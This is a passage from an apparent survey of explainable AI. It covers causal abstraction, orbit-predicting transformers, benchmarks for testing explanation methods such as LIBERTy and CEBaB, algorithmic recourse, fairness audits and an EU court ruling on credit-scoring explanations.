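The two methods may also be less different than they look. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined networks of both kinds. In one that used averaging, neurons that responded strongly to one number also responded to numbers about 4 away. Each such group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and combining groups with different spacings leaves only one number. The network that added angles did the same, so at this level of description the two networks share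 one algorithm. Whether a network matches a given causal model therefore depends partly on how much detail the model includes.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a clearer test because physicists agree on its causes. Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting stars and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' next positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

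They then tested whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravitation, by which the force between a planet and its star is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. They fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet and used software to search for a formula that fitted its answers. For five samples of solar systems they got five different formulas, all wrong. One was

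F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁))

and three of the five did not include the distance at all. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a collection of rules of thumb instead of one law.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network. A planet's mass barely affects its path, so a record of positions contains little information about that mass, which the force formula needs. That could explain errors involving mass, but not the missing distances.

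Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol, so the network started with no information about which positions were close together. In the trained network, Liu and colleagues found that the best linear reading of the symbols accounted for only 86% of the variation in the coordinates. Without a planet's exact position, a network cannot compute its distance from the star, and so cannot compute the force.

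Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on simpler simulated orbits, using continuous coordinates. They added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that small errors would not build up and send the planet into the sun. They then varied how many past positions the network could see and used linear probes to look for physical quantities in its activations:

| Past positions available | Variation in force that the probes recovered | Variation in the orbit's shape that the probes recovered |
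|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the path and continue along it, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Isaac Newton explained them. With only two positions there is too little information to fit an ellipse directly. For short time steps, Newton's laws give approximately

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

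so the network needs something equivalent to the acceleration, and hence the force.

The networks with longer memories also made better long-range predictions. Choosing the most accurate network would therefore have meant choosing one that had learned elliptical orbits rather than forces. A faithful explanation of that network would describe the planets' paths correctly without explaining why planets follow them.

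Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probes find only what researchers already know to look for. Their probes also show only that the network contains information about the force. They don't show that the network uses this information, and Liu and colleagues didn't edit it to see whether the predicted orbit changed. They chose the restriction to two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs no more. A scientist studying an unfamiliar phenomenon would not know which restriction to choose.

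A network trained on everyday data has many more ways to predict an outcome without learning the mechanism that produces it. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network relies on a feature that happens to accompany the target in its training data, as the COVID-19 networks did with the markers on X-rays.

### Building the structure in

Researchers can train a network to follow a particular causal structure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* turns the interchange intervention from a test into a training method. In the earlier example of adding three digits, pasting activations from (4, 6, 9) into a run on (1, 2, 3) should give 13 if the chosen place holds x + y. If the network outputs something else, such as 16, training adjusts its weights to bring the output closer to 13. The researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs while also training the network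 on its ordinary task.

If the network and the causal model agree after every possible swap, the causal model is by definition a causal abstraction of the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies the method to patients with type 1 diabetes. The researchers first had to decide which part of the network would represent each variable in the causal graph, and they note that different choices can change the results.

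Janzing and colleagues had argued that a network's inputs do not affect one another, so an explanation should not treat them as if they did. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, accept that this is true of ordinary networks and add connections between the inputs. In their example, a network predicts income from socioeconomic status, education and job role. Status affects education and job role, and education affects job role, so they add a connection for each of these effects.

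Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the added connections stay fixed and the rest of the network learns from the recorded inputs. In the second, the network receives recorded values only for inputs that have no causes among the other inputs. It computes the remaining inputs through the added connections, and a penalty discourages differences between the computed and recorded values.

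Suppose the breakfast predictor gained a connection from carbohydrate to glucose with a strength of 0.4, while its other weights stayed the same. Entering a larger breakfast would then also raise the computed glucose, and the two effects on the network's output would cancel, giving a total effect of zero, as in a real patient. We could also measure the direct and indirect effects separately. Reddy and colleagues suggest using such measurements to check for unfairness. For example, someone might accept that status affects predicted income through education, but object to status affecting it directly.

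The drawback is that the network can no longer take every input from the record when it computes these effects. The connection gives the average glucose for a breakfast of a given size, which contains no information about whether a particular patient has diabetes, so the predictor would still need the patient's own reading to make a diagnosis.

Concept bottleneck models extend the idea to images and text. Such a model first estimates concepts that people have named, such as swelling or fever, and then computes its output only from those estimates. If its designers also connect the concepts according to a causal graph, then when a doctor corrects the estimate of one concept, the estimates of that concept's effects change too. However, the part that estimates concepts from the input is still an ordinary network and can rely on shortcuts.

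In all these methods, the structure comes from people rather than being discovered by the network. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) makes this point about interchange intervention training and proposes that networks learn from the results of interventions on their own parts. But these experiments would teach a network about its own organisation, not about the process that produced its data.

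Successful training does not show that the supplied structure is correct. Reddy and colleagues assume that no hidden variable affects two or more of the variables in the graph. If an unrecorded habit rather than the food linked large breakfasts to high glucose, the added connection could still learn a strength of 0.4, because the readings computed with it would fit the records equally well. The network would then contain an effect of breakfast on glucose that does not exist in real patients.

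## What should count as the right answer when explanations are tested?

To test an explanation method, researchers need a correct explanation to compare its results with. Trained networks often don't copy the causal structure of their data, so researchers have to base the correct explanation on either the network or the world. Which methods pass the test can depend on this choice.

### Removing a feature and measuring the damage

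Ablation tests use the model's own behavior as the standard for a correct explanation. The tester removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. A larger drop in performance counts as evidence that the explanation is more faithful. Haufe and colleagues call this the most widely adopted way to measure faithfulness.

Example A, the earlier case of correlated noise, shows what such a test rewards. The best classifier there uses X₂, which contains only noise, to clean up X₁, and it makes errors in 3% of cases. Suppose the data also include a feature X₃ that is pure noise and that the classifier ignores. There are three common ways to remove a feature, and working through the example gives these error rates:

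| Feature removed | Replace it with its average | Shuffle it between cases | Retrain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| X₂ | 13% | 19% | 13% |
| X₃ | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Removing the suppressor variable X₂ at least quadruples the classifier's errors, so an explanation that assigns it importance will look faithful. The Pattern method assigns zero importance to both X₂ and X₃, so it will look worse. Haufe and colleagues consider this a defect that the tests share with the explanation methods they evaluate, since neither properly accounts for how the features depend on one another. But if the question is what the classifier uses, the test correctly separates X₂ from X₃.

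Ablation tests also have a problem by their own standard, because the altered inputs can be unlike any in the training data. Hooker and Mentch made this point about shuffling. *GInX-Eval* raises the same objection to tests of graph neural networks, which process items joined by connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. It proposes retraining the network after removing the connections that an explanation ranks highly.

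However, retraining shifts the standard away from the original model and toward the data. It measures how replaceable a feature is, which depends mostly on how much information the remaining features contain about the target.

Haufe and colleagues add that different measures of faithfulness often rank the same methods differently. A developer can therefore choose a measure that favours a new method.

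### Planting the answer in the data

Other benchmarks take the correct answer from the data. Researchers generate the data themselves, or alter real data, so that they know which features determine the label. Haufe and colleagues' examples include brain scans with artificial lesions and images in which the colour of certain parts of an object determines its class. *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025) does something similar for chemistry, with 50,000 small molecules and seven tasks. In some cases the correct explanation is one part of the molecule, and in others every part matters equally.

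This group includes the 8 × 8 images that Wilming and colleagues used, which had a signal on the left and a distractor that extended to the right. One of their scores sets a threshold that about 90% of the uninformative pixels fall below, then measures what share of the pixels above it are informative. A method can therefore leave out some informative pixels without a penalty, which is fair if the classifier ignored them. But the score still penalizes a method for correctly reporting that a classifier used the uninformative corner.

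The best-scoring methods also produced nearly the same map for a single image as for the whole dataset, even though the image barely resembled the planted signal. Wilming and colleagues infer that these methods depend more on the overall statistics of the training data than on the individual image. That is acceptable for describing the data, but it is a serious weakness in explaining why a classifier gave a particular image its label.

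### When the network has learned something else

*When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) objects that a network can learn to predict the label without using the planted features as the benchmark's designers intended. An explanation method that correctly describes what the network does will then get a low score.

In a typical benchmark for explanations of graph neural networks, researchers attach a small shape to a larger graph and train a network to recognise it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises how Faber and colleagues think this can go wrong. For example, a network that has to distinguish shape A from shape B could answer "A" by default and answer "B" only when it detects evidence of B. When it answers "A", nothing in shape A has caused the answer, but an explanation has to highlight A to be scored as correct.

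A shape may also contain more evidence than the network needs. If the roof is enough to identify a house shape, the network may ignore the walls. An explanation that highlights only the roof would then correctly describe the network but score as incomplete on the benchmark. If a network predicts badly, a low score for the explanation may only show that the network never learned the task.

Tests can also err in the opposite direction. A method that always highlights a node's nearest neighbours could score well without examining the network, if the designers happened to plant the shape there. Explanations of image classifiers raise a similar suspicion, since Haufe and colleagues report that they often resemble the output of a simple edge detector. One check is to replace the network's weights with random numbers. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot be describing what the network learned.

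The objection also matters for real data. Saliency maps revealed that the COVID-19 networks relied on the markers at the edges of X-rays. A benchmark that compared the maps with signs of disease outlined by radiologists would have counted this as an error in the maps.

If the planted features contain all the information about the label, an accurate network must use at least some of them, but it may use only a few and may also use suppressors. Faber and colleagues still favour artificial data and designed three tasks to avoid these problems. The tasks are named infection, community and saturation in the code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) offers a program that generates graphs for the same purpose. Careful design makes an accurate network more likely to rely on the planted shape, but a researcher has to intervene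 on the network or its inputs to confirm that it does.

### From a changed concept to a rewritten text

Another approach controls how the data arise but takes the correct answer from the model's response. *CEBaB* did this in 2022 with short restaurant reviews. Human annotators rewrote each review to change one of four concepts. The researchers took the difference between a language model's outputs for the two versions as the correct effect of the concept, and scored explanation methods by how close their estimates came to it.

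*LIBERTy* replaces the human editors with equations. It has three datasets, each with at least eight concepts, counting the one that the model has to predict:

- Interviews with nurses, from which a model predicts whether the nurse has experienced no violence, verbal violence or physical violence at work. The causal graph comes from a study of nurses in Minnesota.
- Posts on a medical forum, from which a model predicts migraine, sinusitis or influenza. Here the disease causes the symptoms.
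- Personal statements by job applicants, from which a model predicts how strong the candidate is. Gender affects this only indirectly, through education and what follows from it.

In the nurse dataset, two of the equations are

D = 0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + noise

V = 0.5(G + D) − 0.2(A + R + L + T + S) + 0.8 + noise

where D is the nurse's department, V is violence, G is gender (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), R is race, A is age, L is the type of licence, T is years of experience and S is seniority. Each variable is a numbered category, so the computer rounds the results to whole numbers and keeps them within the permitted range.

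One published example concerns a 43-year-old African American man (race code 0) who works in psychiatry (department 2). Suppose his noise term in the first equation is 0.8. Then D = 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.7, which rounds to 2. The researchers keep the noise and change only G to find out what would have happened if he had been a woman. Now D = 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to 1, the intensive care unit. If his other details stay the same and the noise in the second equation is at its average of 0.3, V falls from 2 (physical violence) to 1 (verbal violence). Half of the fall comes directly from gender and half from the change of department.

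The language model GPT-4o then writes an interview for each version. It receives the concept values, a template for the conversation and some facts about the nurse's life, but not the causal graph. The template and the facts are the same both times, and the researchers turn off random sampling so that the texts don't differ by chance. In the second interview the nurse is a woman who works in intensive care, but she is still 43 and took up Spanish after turning 40.

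The rewriting goes further than the equations require. The man says that he first trained as a registered nurse and then chose a more junior licence, while the woman describes her training differently. A model that reads both interviews might react to that difference. The researchers count GPT-4o as part of the data-generating process, so by their definition any such reaction is part of the effect of gender. Thirteen annotators gave the pairs an average plausibility rating of 4.44 out of 5. The texts conveyed 94% of the concept values correctly, but only 85% in the job applications.

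Finally, the researchers run the model they want to explain on both texts and subtract one set of outputs from the other. The difference is the correct answer for that model and that nurse.

### How well do explanations predict the change?

An explanation method has to estimate the same difference without seeing the second text. *LIBERTy* reports two scores. The error distance averages three measures of how far the estimated changes in the outputs are from the real ones, and a perfect score is 0. Order-faithfulness measures whether the explanation correctly identifies which of two changes to the same text, such as a change of gender and a change of age, has the higher effect on each output. A perfect score is 1.

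Suppose changing gender lowers the probability a model assigns to physical violence by 0.40, and changing age lowers it by 0.10. An explanation that estimates these reductions as 0.20 and 0.05 gets both sizes wrong, which increases its error distance, but gets their order right.

The researchers tested two main approaches on five models. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Pro) edits the text to change the concept, and the method compares the tested model's outputs for the original and edited texts. The second, matching, searches a set of existing texts for the three most similar ones that already have the desired value of the concept, and uses the tested model's outputs for those. The versions of matching differ in how they measure similarity.

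| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching by a network fine-tuned on the same prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concept values (better of two versions) | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general-purpose text similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Fine-tuned matching had an advantage with one of the five models to be explained, a fine-tuned version of the small language model DeBERTa, because it measures similarity with another fine-tuned DeBERTa. Its error distance for that model was 0.16, compared with 0.39 for Qwen-2.5 and 0.48 for GPT-4o. It still had the best average scores for Qwen-2.5 and GPT-4o, but by a smaller margin. For GPT-4o's judgements of job applications, the edits had the lowest error, at 0.43 compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching.

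### Why the ranking reversed

Gat and colleagues found in 2023 that edits by a language model beat matching on *CEBaB*, probably because its correct answers come from reviews edited by people. People who have to change one concept in a restaurant review usually alter a few words and leave the rest alone. A language model does much the same, so the model being explained gives similar outputs for both sets of edited reviews.

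*LIBERTy* instead derives its second texts from its equations. A person asked to turn the male nurse into a woman would probably change the name and the stated gender, but would have no reason to move her from psychiatry to intensive care. Matching does better because it uses other interviews produced by the same equations, where women tend to work in different departments from men.

The researchers conclude that agreement with human edits measures how well a method imitates human editing, not how well it estimates causal effects. That is too harsh on *CEBaB*, because a careful edit that keeps everything else fixed does reveal a causal effect, the model's response to the changed words. *LIBERTy* measures the response to a change whose consequences have spread through the text. The two responses can differ as much as the effects of editing the carbohydrate entry and eating the larger breakfast,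 so a method that estimates one correctly may do badly on a test of the other.

A language model could make the wider changes if it knew about them. The researchers tried four sets of instructions on the job applications. Some listed the concepts that the change might affect and the ones Gemini should leave alone. The error distance ranged only from 0.54 to 0.59. The researchers describe the instructions they chose for the main experiments as the best of the four, but simpler ones scored slightly better. Even the most detailed instructions did not include the equations, so Gemini had to guess how much each concept should change.

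Differences in style may also have contributed to Gemini's disadvantage, since GPT-4o wrote both the correct second texts and the texts available for matching, whereas Gemini wrote the edits. The comparison doesn't show how much of the disadvantage came from Gemini's writing rather than its assumptions about causes.

### When the model and the data disagree

Because the researchers wrote the equations, they could also calculate how much each concept really affects the outcome and compare this with how much it affects each model's prediction. For each change of a concept, they added up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the three possible answers, which gives a number between 0 and 2, and then averaged over the changes. In the nurse dataset, the averages include these:

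| | Gender | Age | Race | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on violence | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| Effect on Qwen-2.5's prediction | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| Effect on GPT-4o's prediction | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.20 |

The researchers had fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 on interviews from this process, and it came close to the true effects. GPT-4o received only instructions and had no opportunity to learn the invented equations, so its lower figure for gender does not reflect a failure to learn from the data.

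The researchers suggest that OpenAI's post-training made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic details. This fits the figures for gender and age, but GPT-4o reacted more strongly to race than the equations justify. Some of its reaction to gender may be a reaction to department, because changing a nurse's gender often changes the department mentioned in the interview, and GPT-4o responded to a change of department almost as much as the real outcome did.

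A faithful explanation of GPT-4o should report that gender has a weak effect on the model, 0.59, even though its effect in the data is strong. A benchmark that took its correct answers from the equations would mark that explanation wrong and reward one that reported the effect in the data, 1.27. For Qwen-2.5, gender has almost the same effect in the model as in the data, so a test on that model could hardly distinguish an explanation of the model from a description of the data. Researchers have to test a method on models whose effects differ from those in the data to find out which of the two it provides.

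In the dataset of medical posts, sensitivity to light is an effect of migraine, so adding or removing the symptom does not change which disease the patient has. But the symptom's average effect on GPT-4o's diagnosis is 0.88, the largest for any of the seven symptoms. GPT-4o is right to treat the symptom as evidence, and an explanation of its diagnosis that gave the symptom no weight would be wrong.

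The researchers accept that their causal graphs simplify the world, but argue that this doesn't matter because an explanation only has to be faithful to the model. The simplification doesn't affect how GPT-4o responds to a given pair of texts, but the graph determines what the second text contains. If gender had no effect on department in the equations, the second interview would still take place in psychiatry, and the correct answer for the same model could be different.

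### A close imitation that predicts badly

Researchers also test surrogate explanations, which are simple models trained to imitate complicated ones. They usually score a surrogate on fidelity, how closely its outputs agree with those of the original model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) examines whether a surrogate with high fidelity also captures what makes the original model accurate.

Eshbaugh trained a small neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. For comparison, Eshbaugh also fitted a linear model directly to the real costs. The scores are values of R², the share of variation that a model accounts for:

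| Comparison | R² |
|---|---|
| Surrogate with the network's outputs (fidelity) | 0.92 |
| Network with real costs | 0.87 |
| Linear model with real costs | 0.78 |
| Surrogate with real costs | 0.67 |

The surrogate imitated the network closely but predicted costs worse than a linear model fitted without using the network. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's advantage comes from the part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses. That explains the gap between 0.78 and 0.87, because no linear model of these inputs can reproduce an advantage that comes from curved relationships and interactions. It doesn't explain why the surrogate did worse than the other linear model.

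A short calculation shows what would explain it. Let y be the real cost, f the network's output and e = f − y the network's error. Write L( ) for the best linear fit to a quantity. If both linear models use the same cases and inputs, then

L(f) = L(y) + L(e)

The surrogate equals the ordinary linear model plus the part of the network's error that is a linear function of the inputs. For example, if the network overestimated costs more and more as people got older, the surrogate would reproduce this mistake, while the ordinary linear model would not. The surrogate can therefore never fit better than the ordinary linear model on the cases used for fitting, and if it fits worse, the difference comes entirely from the network's errors.

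But the published figures are hard to reconcile with this account. The surrogate's shortfall is 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11 of the variation in costs, and the network's squared error is 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 of it. For the account to hold, about 85% of the network's squared error would have to be linear in the inputs. A linear correction would then raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, and it would be strange for training to miss such an easy improvement. More likely, the models were fitted or scored on different cases, or the procedure differed in some other way. Eshbaugh doesn't describe how the insurance data were divided. The gap of 0.11 is therefore weak evidence about how much accuracy a faithful surrogate usually loses.

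A second experiment gives better evidence that fidelity and accuracy can diverge. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, and again fitted a linear surrogate. Fidelity was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top 10%. In the middle range, the surrogate's typical error was 0.20 larger than the network's. The network had no training data from the top 10%, and its error rose from 0.52 to 0.93 there. The surrogate's error in that group was 0.09 smaller than the network's. A tester who took the network as the standard would count the surrogate's departures from it as equally serious in both groups, even though they made the predictions more accurate in the top 10%.

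## Which explanation serves someone who will act on it?

A refused loan applicant might ask why the lender refused, what would change the decision, or what would make them more likely to repay. A correct answer to one of these questions can be bad advice if the applicant uses it to answer another.

Suppose that an applicant's chance of repaying, in percent, is

40 + 0.5 × salary + savings + 10 × care

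Salary and savings are in thousands of euros, and care is 1 for people who manage money carefully and 0 for everyone else. (The formula suits modest salaries only, since high earners would get more than 100%.) People save part of what they earn, so each extra €1,000 of salary adds €300 to savings. The lender can't observe care, but it knows who uses a budgeting app. So far, all the careful applicants have used one and nobody else has. The lender's model therefore computes

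40 + 0.5 × salary + savings + 10 × app

and accepts anyone who scores at least 76. An applicant with a salary of €40,000, savings of €8,000 and no app scores 68. Installing the app would not make this person any more careful.

| Change | Score if only that entry changes | Score after the real change | Real chance of repaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install the app | 78 | 78 | 68% |
| Save €8,000 more | 76 | 76 | 76% |
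| Earn €10,000 more | 73 | 76 | 76% |

The raise adds 5 points directly and another 3 through extra savings, which an edit to the salary entry alone would miss.

The missing app lowered the applicant's score by 10 points, more than the shortfall of 8, so an honest explanation of the refusal has to mention it. All three changes would reverse the decision, but only saving or earning more would make repayment more likely. Input effects explain why the lender refused, world-to-output effects determine what would change the decision, and outcome effects determine what would help with repayment. Chen and colleagues measured only input effects when they edited loan applicants' records.

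### What each kind of advice optimises

Researchers use the word recourse for a person's means of reversing an unfavourable decision. Three methods look for the cheapest way to do this, but they define success differently:

| Method | What it minimises | Condition it must meet |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Cost of changing the record from x to x′ | The model accepts x′ |
| Causal recourse | Cost of an action a | P(model accepts \| x, do(a)) ≥ t |
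| Improvement-focused recourse | Cost of an action a | P(good real outcome \| x, do(a)) ≥ t |

Here x is the applicant's present record and t is the required probability of success. If the app is the easiest change, the first two methods recommend it. Improvement-focused recourse never recommends it, because the app has no effect on repayment.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations to help people understand decisions, contest them and alter future ones. The method is easy to use because it needs no causal model of the world, but the lack of one is a weakness when people act on the result.

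*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) introduced causal recourse to correct this. In its example, a bank lends if salary plus five times the account balance is at least $225,000. An applicant has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. The nearest counterfactual explanation is a balance of $30,000. But people save 30% of their salary, so a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to the balance and meet the threshold (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000). The raise takes about half as much effort as adding $5,000 to the balance, if effort is measured by dividing each change by the feature's range.

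Ignoring causes can also produce advice that fails. Rice farmers following a counterfactual explanation might move their paddy uphill, but higher ground is colder, so the predicted yield might not change. Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the features named in a counterfactual explanation is generally certain to work only if those features don't affect any others.

They also compared the methods on German credit data, using 50 people whom a model had classed as risky. Acting on counterfactual explanations took on average 39% more effort than causal recourse for a logistic regression and 65% more for a decision tree. For one 32-year-old man, the counterfactual explanation amounted to waiting six years. With causal recourse, he would wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan. Causal recourse could not have required more effort, because it searches for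 the action that works with the least effort. The size of the difference depends on how effort is measured and on causal equations the researchers fitted to an assumed graph. According to *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though a method that uses only the graph can find actions that will probably work.

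### Acceptance without improvement

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, object that causal recourse still aims to change the model's output. They imagine a hospital that admits visitors without a recent test only if a model predicts they don't have Covid. Both older methods might tell a visitor to take cough drops, which would change the prediction without curing the infection. Changing the prediction without improving the real outcome is called gaming.

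The researchers tested the three methods on simulated people, with the true causal equations available. One dataset concerned programmers, whose skill depends on education and experience and shows in their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Another imitated a real Covid screening model. The figures below for causal and improvement-focused recourse are for the versions that use each person's own data and aim for a 95% chance of success. "Other models" have similar accuracy to the original and were trained on the same data.

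| Data and method | People whose real outcome became good | Acceptance by other models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers, counterfactual | 0% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programmers, causal | 0% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programmers, improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid, counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid, causal | 0% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid, improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

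The zeros partly reflect how difficult the researchers assumed each change would be. They rated a thousand extra contributions on GitHub at 0.1 and one step up in education at 5, so the easiest way to be accepted was to pad the profile. In a third dataset, where every feature was a cause of the outcome and gaming was impossible, causal recourse led to a good outcome for 49% of people, compared with 41% for counterfactual explanations.

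König and colleagues conclude that advice aimed only at getting a model to accept someone is unlikely to work on other models. Their programmer data give this some support, but their Covid data contradict it. If every model learns from the same records that a cough predicts infection, suppressing the cough with cough drops will produce a favourable prediction from all of them.

Improvement usually brings acceptance too, provided that the model remains accurate for people who have followed the advice. Suppose that the advice gives people a 95% chance of a good outcome, and the model accepts anyone it gives more than 50%. An accurate model's average score for these people must then be 95%. Rejected people score at most 50% and accepted people at most 100%, so at least 90% of them must be accepted to reach that average. In general, if γ is the chance of a good outcome and t is now the model's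 threshold, the share accepted is at least

(γ − t) / (1 − t)

The method requires knowing which features cause the outcome, and advice tailored to one person also requires the complete causal equations. König and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is rarely available. They reply, correctly, that nobody can guide action without causal knowledge, but a lender whose causal graph is wrong could still lead applicants to make expensive, unnecessary changes.

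### When many people follow the same advice

Lenders retrain their models, and by then some of the new data may come from people who followed earlier advice. Suppose that many refused applicants install the budgeting app. Among people with a salary of €40,000, savings of €8,000 and the app, let s be the share who are careful. An accurate retrained model will give them all a score of

68 + 10s

They need 76%, so the lender will refuse all of them once more than a fifth are not careful. That includes the careful ones it used to accept, who still have a 78% chance of repaying. The advice to save €8,000 more remains good because the new savers still have no app and repay as often as the model predicts.

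*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) calls advice performatively valid if everyone who follows it and would then be accepted by the original model is also accepted by the best retrained model. The paper proves that, without hidden confounders, this can fail in only two ways. First, the advice may tell people to change an effect of the outcome, such as GitHub activity, which is a sign of skill. Second, the model or the advice may depend on such an effect, even if the advice is to change a cause.

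In their example of the latter, programmers with and without a degree each have an unrecorded level of autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. Those without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and only the qualified ones are active on GitHub. Those with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and all of them are active. The model accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified, so it rejects exactly those with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they earn degrees, only those above 0.45 become qualified, or about 18%, compared with 55% of the original graduates. The new and original graduates have identical records, so once the new ones make up 20% of the data, the retrained model rejects every graduate.

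An adviser who used everything known about the rejected applicants would see the 18% figure and probably not recommend a degree. An adviser who knew only the causal graph would have to use the average effect on the whole population, which suggests a 55% chance of success.

König and colleagues show that advice to change only causes is safe under certain further conditions, for example if the relationships are linear with additive noise. In their simulation of college admissions based on predicted first-year grades, the acceptance rate for people who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80% after retraining. The acceptance rate for people who had followed improvement-focused recourse did not change in any of the simulations. Each simulation had one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change, so the 80% fall illustrates how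 badly such advice can fail but doesn't measure how often it fails.

### Auditing for discrimination

Auditors also act on explanations, for example by telling a company to remove an input. Haufe and colleagues warn that a high importance score for a protected attribute, such as race or gender, may only mean that the model is using it like a suppressor variable, to remove the attribute's influence from other inputs.

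*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) describes a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else. As an example with invented numbers, let A be 1 for people of that race, who make up half of all drivers, and 0 for everyone else. Let U be aggressiveness, with a variance of 1 and independent of A. The preference for red cars is X = U + A, and the accident risk is U. The best linear formula that uses only X gives it a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. If the formula can also use A, the best one is X − A, which equals U.

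| Formula for the risk score | Effect of changing only the race entry | Effect of race through all the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8X | 0 | +0.8 |
| X − A | −1 | 0 |
| X + A | +1 | +2 |

An auditor who forbade any weight on race would approve the formula that overcharges people of that race and reject X − A, which treats the groups equally. But the weight alone doesn't show that X − A is fair. If the insurer used X − A in a country where race had no effect on car colour, X would equal U and people of that race would get an undeserved discount. An auditor has to know how strongly race affects the other inputs to tell whether a weight on race cancels that effect or gives one group an unfair advantage.

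*Proxy use* is a narrower test. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) defines a proxy as something that correlates with a protected class and influences the output. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) applies the idea to parts of a model. The test needs no causal graph of the world, only access to the model and data on who belongs to which group. Car colour would count as a proxy in all three formulas, including X − A, where the weight on race cancels car colour's link with race. The test is therefore better at finding inputs to investigate than at deciding whether the model discriminates.

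Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, use interventions on the proxy itself, partly because it is hard to say what an intervention on someone's race would be. Suppose that a proxy P, such as a name, affects another input X with strength β, and the model gives them weights λ_P and λ_X. Changing P by one unit then changes the output by

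λ_P + λ_X β

The proxy P has no overall effect if λ_P = −λ_X β. Dropping P from the model sets λ_P to zero, but the λ_X β term remains, so this removes the overall effect only if P doesn't affect the model's other inputs.

An auditor must also decide which influences are acceptable. Kilbertus and colleagues discuss admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate overall because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, their rate was slightly higher than men's. Someone who accepts choice of department as a fair reason will see no discrimination against women, but someone who thinks unfair pressure shaped that choice may disagree. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) considers a driving licence that depends on predicted accidents. A severe visual impairment is a protected disability, but it also reduces driving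 ability, so it seems fair for the prediction to take that ability into account.

In both the red car and impaired driver examples, a protected attribute influences the output through another input. The examples differ in whether that input affects accidents, which is a fact about the world, not the model. Data alone may not reveal such facts. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on the joint distribution of the attribute, features and outcome can generally determine whether the best predictor discriminates in their sense, even if everyone agrees on which influences are acceptable.

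### What the law requires

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked for an explanation under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case, C-203/22, in February 2025.

The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", and handing over an algorithm is not enough, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

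This ruling mainly concerns why the lender refused. The Court also says it could be appropriate to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. "You would have been accepted with a budgeting app" would fit that description, but it is a statement about the past decision and the data in the record, and installing the app may not work next time. Nothing in the press release requires advice on how to become more likely to repay.

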